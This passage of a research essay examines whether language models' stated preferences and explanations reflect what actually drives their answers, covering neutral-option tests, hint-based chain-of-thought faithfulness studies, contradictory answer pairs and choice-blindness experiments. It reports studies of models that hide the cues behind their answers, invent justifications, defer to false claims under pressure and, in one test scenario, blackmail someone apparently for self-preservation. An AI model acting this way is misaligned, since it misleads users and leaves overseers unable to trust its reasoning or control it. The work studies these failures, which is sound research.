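A more direct way to find out whether a choice is a tie is to offer the model a neutral option. Khan and colleagues did this to test a claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, placing lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries, pair by pair and in both directions. One version used a four-point scale, which forced the model to lean towards one country. The other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

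On the four-point scale, GPT-4o produced a ranking of countries, broadly as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, so every country received the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking came largely from how the question was asked, not from a stable preference. They averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted utility curves, so their four-point result repeats the general finding but not the exact measurement.

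Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose the logits are 1 for country X, 0 for country Y and 8 for "No preference". At temperature 1, the model picks the neutral option 99.9% of the time. If that option is removed, it picks X 73% of the time. A strong neutral option can hide a lean towards X, so neutral answers don't rule one out. But the forced ranking doesn't show that the lean ever affects what the model says when it may decline to choose.

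A defender of the forced choice could say that the neutral option just gives the model a way to avoid choosing. Developers train chatbots to treat people equally, and the model may have learned to answer "No preference" to any prompt that sets one nationality against another. Claude Opus 4's refusals to take a side disappeared when the prompt included arguments, which shows that such habits can depend on the form of a question. If GPT-4o's neutrality is a similar habit, it is weak evidence of how close the choice was.

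One could test for this by making the sides unequal and keeping the neutral option. A model that values lives equally should choose to save a thousand people in one country over one person in another, while a model that answers "No preference" by reflex would still do so. Smaller differences, such as eleven lives against ten, would show how small a gap is enough to make the model choose a side.

Even if GPT-4o learned its neutrality in training, the neutrality would be no less real than the ranking, which also came from training. Buchanan and Foster trained the small Llama model towards a chosen level of risk aversion, with a penalty for favouring either slot when the portfolios were the same. On new portfolios, the model's estimated risk aversion was 0.00456 against a target of 0.0045, and it split its probability almost evenly between identical options. A deliberately trained preference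 can therefore pass the same tests as any other. The thousand-lives test would check whether a preference responds to the substance of a question, which is what matters.

It is also unusually easy to be neutral about whether a life in Nigeria counts for as much as a life in France. Most people would say they count the same, so "No preference" is close to the right answer. On compulsory voting, "No preference" would be one position among several, and there is no reason to expect a model to choose it every time.

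Neutral options have their own problems. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a person's ranking of items and asked what followed from it. Sometimes the ranking didn't determine an answer. For example, if neither of two bundles beats the other item by item, a ranking of single items doesn't determine which bundle the person would prefer. These are logic problems, not contested questions, but they show how models respond when the information they have doesn't settle the answer.

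The models mostly answered anyway. When comparing bundles, all four nearly always chose the one with the single best item, even when it held only that item and the other held twenty. They seldom said they were making an assumption. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" made models better at recognising such cases overall. But on questions about incomplete rankings, it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the answer followed from the information given. A model that picks a neutral option may have recognised a tie, or it may just tend to pick such options.

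The best-item rule also shows a limit of the swap test. The rule gives the same answer in either order, so the algebra would give a large content gap and no sign of a tie. A model could settle contested questions in a similar way, perhaps by always favouring the option that restricts people least. Its answer would stay the same across orders and wordings and would count as a stable view, but it would not be a judgement of the arguments about turnout and accountability.

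### One near-tie or several firm rankings

An even split could mean that the model has almost no preference between the options, as assumed so far, or that it draws on two firm rankings that disagree. If half its answers come from a ranking that favours X by 3 logits and half from one that favours Y by 3 logits, it picks X half the time, as it would with a gap of zero. Swapping the order of the options won't distinguish these two cases.

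In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for the difference in the pattern of choices across many pairs. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings and both orders. In the Moral Machine task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which is a contested question. In the other three, they chose the funnier joke, which is a matter of taste, and the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life, which are matters of fact.

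If a single ranking plus random noise produced the choices, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this and compared the shortfall with what noise alone would produce. They rejected the single noisy ranking for nearly every combination of model and task. It still failed when the wording and the order were held fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

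Their alternative is a mixture. For each comparison, the model in effect draws one of up to five rankings and then chooses according to it, with some noise. Within a ranking that gives items i and j the scores θ(i) and θ(j), the probability of choosing i is

p = α/2 + (1 − α) s(θ(i) − θ(j))

The term α is the share of answers that come from a fair coin flip, a tie-break that depends on neither position nor content. The researchers included it because model outputs sometimes describe the choice as random, particularly in hard ethical cases.

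Human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas mostly followed one of two rankings. One, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of comparisons, and the other, which protects doctors and executives, accounted for 26%. A single ranking, similar to the more common human one, was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, while describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's took an effective 4.9 rankings. When a model like DeepSeek-R1 14B splits evenly on who should be sacrificed, the split may come from strong but conflicting rankings rather than a near-tie between the options.

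The mixture usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking, and often better. The number of rankings is less certain. The analysis allowed at most five, so 4.9 is close to the maximum, and in simulations with a known answer the method became unreliable at five. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to a single ranking, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking almost everywhere. Some of the inconsistency must therefore have another source. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between related comparisons could produce the same pattern, and they claim only that the models choose as if they held several rankings.

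A model that produces several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B scored 4.9 on city populations, where only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to confusion about particular facts, and the results on moral dilemmas to a plurality of values. That's plausible, but the statistics are the same in both cases, and a model can also be confused about ethics.

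### Utilities that don't predict effort

A fitted utility may predict which letter a model picks and nothing else. We expect people's preferences to show up in other behaviour too, such as working harder for an outcome they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this holds for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used forced choices to fit each model's utilities for four kinds of outcome: lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species, and the adoption of particular government policies. Of these, the policies are closest to contested questions.

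The fits predicted the models' picks on choices held back from the fitting 94.4% of the time on average, with 93.4% for nationalities and 92.1% for policies. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other models compared each pair of entries without seeing the promise.

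The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better, because urging them to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and those entries won 76.8% of the time. The consequences of winning could also matter, since entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor when a win would fund something plainly harmful.

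Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their results support this well for effort on writing tasks, but they don't show that the choices were arbitrary. A professional translator might care a great deal which charity a sponsor supports and still translate equally well whatever the charity, because translators can be separately committed to doing the job properly. The harmful causes are also a special case, because the researchers picked ones that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

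The result also fits what happened when GPT-4o could answer "No preference". A model's leanings between nationalities can be consistent enough to predict its next forced choice but too weak to outweigh a neutral option, let alone change the quality of an essay. High accuracy on held-out choices shows that the fitted ranking usually identifies the favoured side, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly the model favours that side.

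Effort may be the wrong place to look for a model's view on a contested question, since people mostly ask chatbots for answers and advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' measured preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. If that pattern holds for politics, a model that leans towards compulsory voting in a forced choice might also lean that way when giving advice, without writing a better essay in its favour.

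## Explanations checked against a known cause

Swapping the options can show that position decided a model's answer, and therefore that the model's argument for it left out the deciding factor. Readers can't tell this from the argument alone, so they need separate evidence of what caused the answer before they can call the explanation false.

Researchers have identified what caused a model's answer by planting hints in the prompt, finding contradictions among its answers, and tracing its computation. Nearly all of this work uses questions with correct answers, because they make it easier to tell when something other than the merits influenced the model.

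### Hints planted in the prompt

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which gave models reasoning problems with an added cue that should not affect their answers, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the answers shifted systematically towards the cue and that the written reasoning never mentioned it. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design.

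Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight reasoning models, the newest from around the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint.

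| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got the answer from a key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Hidden-looking tags contain the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |

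Across all five hints, the acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both this study and Chen's, scored 74.8% here and 39% there. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so the higher rates here do not show progress since Chen's study.

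The two hints with the lowest rates are the ones most like a conversation about politics, where people mention what a respected person thinks or what the model told them last week. But the 35.5% acknowledgment rate is probably too low. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that was already wavering could switch to the hinted answer by chance and have no influence to acknowledge. A sixth condition gives some idea of how often this happens. Young added no text and only moved the wrong answer into the first slot, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If wavering also accounts for 186 of the 650 changes in the last row, the acknowledgment rate for the rest is about 50%. This correction is rough because some of the 186 may be real order effects.

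A model can also mention a factor without admitting that it affected the answer. A looser scoring method, which accepted telltale phrases such as a reference to what the professor believes, put acknowledgment of the professor at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the stricter method. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in many cases they apparently didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, a model could mention that the user favours compulsory voting while recommending it, and still leave the reader thinking that the user's view didn't influence the recommendation.

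The final answer shown to the user may be even less informative than the thinking text. Counting keywords, Young found some acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young says the models suppress what they recognize internally, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Nobody had asked the models what influenced them, and a short answer to a chemistry question leaves out most things.

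Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint leads to an answer that the model can defend on other grounds, so its chain of thought makes sense without mentioning the hint. The same is true of every hint on a contested question, because there is a respectable argument for whichever side the hint favours.

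### Answers that contradict each other

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether models also leave things out of their explanations when no hint has been planted. They used 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as the lengths of books, the positions of towns and the release dates of films. In each pair, they asked whether X exceeds Y and, separately, whether Y exceeds X. They asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the models had to reason step by step before answering yes or no.

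Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and yes again when asked the reverse. It gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages in answering both questions. But it gave *The Great Hunt* over 800 pages in seven of the ten answers to the first question, and about 600 in all ten answers to the second. Read alone, each answer is a clear comparison of two page counts.

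Ignorance alone would produce a few contradictions, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for calling a pair unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers across the group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. And the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean. The suspected cause is therefore a habit, such as saying yes when asked whether one book is longer than another, and no chain of thought gives that habit as its reason.

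| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
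| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

The low rates in the right-hand column call for caution, because a human check still found about 2% of the pairs ambiguous after five rounds of filtering. That is higher than the unfaithfulness rate of nine of the sixteen entries. One of Claude's contradictions concerned the area of the city of Mérida, which one encyclopaedia page gives as 27 square kilometres and another as 59. Ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 13%, but it could explain a good part of the best models' low rates.

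Letting models answer "N/A" was of limited help. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76%, GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly. More thinking didn't reliably help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information when its thinking budget was small, but with a large budget it sometimes reasoned for longer and made up grounds for a yes or a no.

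Contradiction doesn't prove rationalization, though. Perhaps the order of the names affected which page count the model recalled. In that case the model believed 800 in one run and 600 in the other, and its reason was mistaken but faithful, since the page count did produce the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against this reading. The errors follow the question group's general lean, which independent memory slips wouldn't do. The researchers could also partly predict the lean from one model's internal state before it had written any reasoning.

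The best evidence comes from pairs of questions in which the model's facts stay the same but its argument changes. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared latitudes and correctly said no 198 times out of 200. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it said no 126 times out of 200, often arguing that places on different continents are too far apart for "south of" to mean anything. Faulty recall can't explain that. But among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, typically only 18% of those pairs had a change in the argument and not in the facts. In 52%, only the facts changed, so faulty recall could still be the explanation.

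Some of the remaining cases look more like slips than rationalizations. In one pattern, which Arcuschin and colleagues call answer flipping, the model correctly reasons that the answer is yes but writes "no" in the last line. They describe this pattern as less common in the main text, but in the appendix they report it in 68.8% of GPT-4o-mini's unfaithful pairs and 93.7% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. The patterns overlap, and the automatic raters agreed only moderately on them. Still, reasoning that supports the opposite answer does little to justify a biased one. The researchers say they have not settled which way the causation runs.

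Their method only partly applies to contested questions. A model that says yes to making voting compulsory and yes to keeping it voluntary has contradicted itself, just as it would on a factual question. But a change of argument between the two answers is no longer suspicious, since turnout is a real reason to make voting compulsory and personal freedom is a real reason to keep it voluntary. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise say that false explanations are harder to spot in subjective judgments, where several valid arguments may exist.

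### Tracing the computation

A more direct approach is to compare what the network computes with what the model writes. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic traced in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one.

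The model's answer is right and would be the same every time, so this is not a close call or a tie-break, but its account of how it reached the answer is still wrong. That account probably came from a ready-made theory, as it did for the people Nisbett and Wilson described. Training adjusts a model until its sums are right, but the model learns to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing forces its explanation to match the method it uses.

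Tracing a model this way takes a lot of work, and the traces capture only part of what the network does. Addition is also an unusually favourable case, because there is a definite method to compare with the trace. It is less clear what a trace of a model's answer on compulsory voting would have to show to establish whether accountability was the reason.

### An omitted cause and an idle reason

Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours compulsory voting. The model writes three paragraphs about turnout and then comes down in favour, without saying that the mention of the professor changed its answer. The paragraphs about turnout may still have affected the answer too.

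Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests treat an incomplete explanation as if it were an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. They ran the usual test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. They then ran other tests on the chains of thought that left it out.

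One test replaced the whole chain of reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. This shows that the text affected the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning did, because a chain usually includes its conclusion. A rambling chain that ended with "so the answer is C" would also pass, because deleting the chain deletes that statement too.

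They also sampled many chains for each question and asked how often at least one in a batch mentioned the hint. For the model Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the figure rose to nearly 90% in batches of sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava take this to mean that single chains omit the hint for lack of room. But if each chain has a chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k chains does so is

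1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 13% and k at 16, the chance that at least one explanation mentions the professor is already 89%. But a reader gets only one explanation, which on these numbers would usually not mention the professor. For the other two kinds of hint, larger batches made hardly any difference, so lack of room doesn't seem to be the problem there.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the same conclusion in *Thought Branches*. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model noticeably more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first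 two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

A model that had never seen the hint gave the hinted answer more often as the pasted fragments got longer, which suggests that the stated reasoning influenced the answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have acted through many small decisions about which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts in such chains, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

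On this account, the paragraphs about turnout did lead to the answer, and the professor is the reason the model wrote about turnout rather than freedom. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three questions: whether the chain contains the information that determines the answer, whether anything in the prompt affects the answer without going through the chain, and whether the chain itself affects the answer. A chain can affect the answer and still omit something in the prompt that mattered. The omission misleads because someone who reads about turnout will expect the model to give the same answer when nobody mentions the professor.

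Macar and colleagues' approach can also show when a stated reason has little effect on what a model does. They studied a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves, and often write sentences about the importance of their own survival. The researchers regenerated the reasoning from those sentences onwards and kept the versions in which the idea of survival never reappeared. The models' final actions hardly changed. Sentences in which the model formed its plan had more effect. The stated concern for survival was therefore probably not the motive, even though it appeared before the blackmail and seemed to explain it.

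### Whether close choices get worse explanations

If chance or an option's position decides near-ties, the model's explanations should be least reliable where its preference is weakest. The evidence for this is partial, and it suggests that explanations of firm choices can also be unreliable, for a different reason.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three small models favoured an answer before they did any reasoning. Their measure is the entropy of the answer probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

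H = −(1/ln n) Σ p(i) ln p(i)

Here n is the number of options. With two options, a split of 51% to 49% scores almost exactly 1, and a split of 95% to 5% scores about 0.29. The models then wrote a rationale and gave a final answer. Four larger models read the rationale and voted on which answer it supported. Wan and colleagues call a model unfaithful if its final answer differed from the one chosen by the vote.

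The model more often argued for one answer and picked another when its initial belief was weak. The measure catches this mismatch, but it misses confabulation, in which a model picks an answer for some other reason and then argues well for it. When the initial belief was strong, the rationales were shorter, focused on the favoured option and mostly supported the answer the model had favoured from the start. They might have matched the answer regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

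A second experiment shows why that agreement proves little. Wan and colleagues gave one model a rationale written by another that contradicted the first model's initial answer. On commonsense questions, OLMo 2 7B followed Mistral 7B's reasoning 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% when it was strong. Mistral followed OLMo's reasoning 83% and 51% of the time. So written reasons had more influence on close choices than on firm ones. The reasons a model gives for a close choice are therefore more likely to have influenced its answer, but slightly different reasons could have produced the opposite answer.

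Macar and colleagues saw something similar in hiring decisions, which are closer to contested questions because reasonable people disagree about them. They had Qwen3 8B decide whether to interview candidates, using eight prompts chosen because its answers to them varied. Its answer was yes 46% of the time on average. The reasons it wrote measurably affected its decisions. For example, writing that the candidate's last job had been more senior made a no more likely. But when the researchers changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity, the mix of reasons shifted, and the model almost never mentioned the name as a factor. So in a close decision, each stated reason can affect the answer while something unstated influences which reasons the model gives.

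The tone of Mistral 7B's explanations on commonsense questions reflected, to some extent, how close the choice was. Wan and colleagues found that its rationales were more likely to state an outright verdict, such as that one option is the most appropriate, when its initial belief was strong. When the belief was weak, they used more words to rule out the alternatives. A careful reader might have noticed the difference, though it is easy to mistake ruling out alternatives for thoroughness.

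Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a less encouraging case in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* A very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote in its thinking that it had guessed, then gave an orderly justification for option C. The researchers found such mismatches more common when they told models to skip the thinking or keep it short. They call this behaviour "scheming", which is a strong word to use of such a small model. It may simply have learned that answers to exam questions come with a derivation.

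Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same with a film whose release date it didn't know. Arcuschin and colleagues asked it whether *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and then the reverse. It answered yes to the first question 25 times out of 25 and to the second 23 times out of 25, inventing a date to fit each time. Some doubt about the dates appeared in about a third of its thinking texts but in none of its final answers.

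These are gaps in knowledge rather than finely balanced judgments, and a model may express the two differently. For contested questions, one could check whether the explanations become more hesitant as the content gap from the swap test shrinks. If a model's explanations sounded equally sure at a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 4, they would not help readers tell a pick from a choice.

### What a plausible reason deserves credit for

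Wang distinguishes between giving a sensible rationale for a choice and explaining it. This distinction leads to the rule that a model should be credited with the strongest claim the evidence supports. A plausible reason is enough to credit it with rationale generation, but crediting it with decision explanation requires evidence that the reason tracks what produced the decision.

One check is to compare the model's reasons with justifications written by a program that sees only the question and the predicted choice. If the program's justifications are just as plausible and just as useful for predicting the next choice, the check has not shown that the model's reasons describe what caused its choice.

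Wang also asks that an explanation have a stated target, such as a preference, a rule, the information used or the influence of the setting. The evidence has to suit that target and distinguish the explanation from what the narrator could write. The claim should stay within the tasks and populations tested. Stating the target in advance matters because a rationale that lists turnout, accountability and fairness will seem correct whichever of them turns out to matter.

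In Wang's cases, the model explains a decision it did not make. A model might explain its own answers more accurately, since the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and some models can report with fair accuracy how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. But the addition example shows that a network can also use one method and describe a different one.

The comparison with a narrator is easy to adapt. If a model favours compulsory voting and cites turnout, a researcher can ask a second model to justify the same answer without seeing the first model's reasons. The researcher then tells the first model to assume equal turnout, as in the earlier turnout test, and checks which justification better predicts its new answer. If the second model's justification predicts it just as well, the first model's explanation may be a good case for compulsory voting,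 but it isn't evidence of special insight into how the model reached its answer.

This standard is demanding, and many human explanations would fail it. An explanation can also meet it only in part. In the example with the professor, turnout may be the argument that led the model to its conclusion without explaining why the model would have concluded something else the day before.

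## What models say when their choice is challenged or swapped

If someone explains a choice they never made, the explanation can't be an account of how they made it. Psychologists have used this idea since 2005 to study confabulation. They secretly replace the option a person chose with the one the person rejected, then ask for reasons. They call it "choice blindness" when the person doesn't notice the swap. With a language model, the experimenter can simply tell it that it chose the other option.

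### People who defend what they rejected

In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). Each person saw fifteen pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

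People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every swap they identified in interviews afterwards, the total was at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some explanations given after a swap cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice and were probably the person's real reason, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

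Moral opinions are closer to contested questions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey that included dilemmas then in the news, and used another trick to reverse some of their recorded answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. According to a summary by Wu, people noticed between a third and a half of these reversals at the time, well above the rate for faces. Firmer attitudes may be harder to swap, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

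Swapping a person's choice can change what they want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people like the swapped-in option more a few seconds later. Wu cites a study in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. In such cases, the swap helps create the preference that the person's reasons were supposed to describe.

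Wu tried the same trick on the kind of judgement developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, Wu labelled the rejected reply as their selection on the next page and asked them to justify the choice. The participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

Not all of the other 91% were confabulations. In 34.5% of swaps, people's reasons described the reply they had chosen, although a different one was on the screen. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to match to either reply, such as "Good response. I like it". The reasons clearly described the swapped-in reply in only 21% of swaps. In one of these, a person had picked a reply explaining how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus, then praised the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, for being "specific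 and accurate".

Wu worries more about training, because developers use such comparisons to build reward models, which score replies and so shape what a chatbot learns to prefer. When Wu reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, one small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alert anyone. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons flipped 40% of that model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest 30%. But the human experiment doesn't show that real training data contain such errors, because people had recorded their choices before the page changed.

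### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies in each condition, at temperature zero. Each model chose which reply was better and gave its reasons. The experimenter then either said, in a friendly tone, that the model had chosen the other reply, or correctly named its choice and urged it to reconsider. In another condition, the model gave only a letter, without reasons, and the experimenter then misstated its choice.

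| What happened | How often models went along with it |
|---|---|
| False attribution after a choice with reasons | At most 1.5% in nine models, 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
| False attribution after a bare letter | Significantly more often in four of the fifteen models; hardly ever in six |
| Correct attribution with pressure to reconsider | Median of 91.4% across thirteen models |

The last row leaves out two models because a coding error had combined pressure with a false attribution.

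In the DeepSeek-V3 exchange described earlier, the model contradicted its own reasons. It first credited Response B with trying to "refocus the conversation on practical steps", but after the false attribution it wrote that B introduced "an unnecessary and confusing tangent". The experimenter had asked what made A stronger, which could explain the new argument, but the model also changed its stated choice, writing "Choice: A".

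A model can catch a false attribution without remembering anything about choosing, because its first answer is still in the conversation and it only has to compare the letter it wrote with the letter the experimenter mentions. Anyone reading the conversation could do the same, so noticing the swap is no evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The people in the face experiment had no written record and had to rely on memory, so they aren't directly comparable with the models.

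To introspect, the model would have to use something about its original choice that isn't in the text, such as how close the choice was. Wu's design can't isolate that, but experiments that insert words into the model's own reply come closer, because they falsify the written record of the choice.

Wu's abstract claims more than the results support. It states that models detect swaps by "shallow text matching", and that acceptance rises from near zero to over 50% without the earlier reasoning. Only one model, DeepSeek-R1, had a rise that large, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models and fell in one, while six caught nearly every false attribution with or without the reasoning. The abstract's "near-universal compliance" under pressure describes the typical model more fairly, although a median doesn't show how much less the most resistant models complied.

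Wu suggests that the six steady models reread the two original replies instead of relying on their own earlier reasons. But they may simply have checked the letter they had chosen, which was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1's actual choice was also visible, yet it accepted the experimenter's false claim in half the trials, which looks more like deference or inattention than forgetting.

The finding that models give up weak preferences more easily also needs care, because Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had picked the reply that human annotators rejected. A model can disagree with annotators and still have a strong preference, and the people in Wu's experiment agreed with those annotators only 56.1% of the time. Models may therefore be giving up unpopular choices more easily, rather than close ones. Measuring the content gap for each pair would test this better.

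### A secret choice that nobody made

In Wu's experiment, the model had made the choice it was asked about. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what happens when there is no earlier choice to report. He gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE", then later asked which option they had chosen.

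A standard language model's internal state depends only on its fixed parameters and the text so far. Every run of the game had the same text up to "DONE", and so the same internal state at that point. If one run later names option 3 and another option 7, the difference can't have existed when the model claimed to be done. It arises only when the software draws the token for the later answer. The two models' answers were in fact spread across the ten options.

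When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, however, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov also had software draw an option at random from the model's own probabilities, then added it to the conversation. The model's later answers followed that option about 99% of the time.

The models also explained their choices after the fact, giving a reason for whichever option the draw had produced. When the prompt stated both a choice and a reason for it, that the option had an even number, they repeated that reason. An earlier study had asked models about a secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted their changing answers as drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift when no choice existed and found that it fell to essentially zero when the prompt stated one.

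Models reliably kept a secret when the text contained it, so this doesn't show that they can't keep one. It also doesn't rule out a leaning shared across runs. If the state at "DONE" had strongly favoured option 8, every run would have named 8 later, and we could reasonably say that the model had already settled on it. A reasoning model might also write down a number in a hidden chain of thought, and then a choice would exist.

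Suppose a user asks a model to decide whether it supports compulsory voting without revealing its answer, and later asks what it decided. If the model has a stable view, "I decided in favour" is harmless, because the model would have given the same answer at any point. But if the model is close to evenly split, it probably decided only when it wrote the word "favour", rather than when it was first asked.

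### How a pick hardens into a position

Shkolnikov's models were right to repeat the choice in the text, because they were asked which option they had chosen. It would be more worrying if an earlier choice also changed which answer a model rates as best. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this with two-option questions about the latitude of cities in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025).

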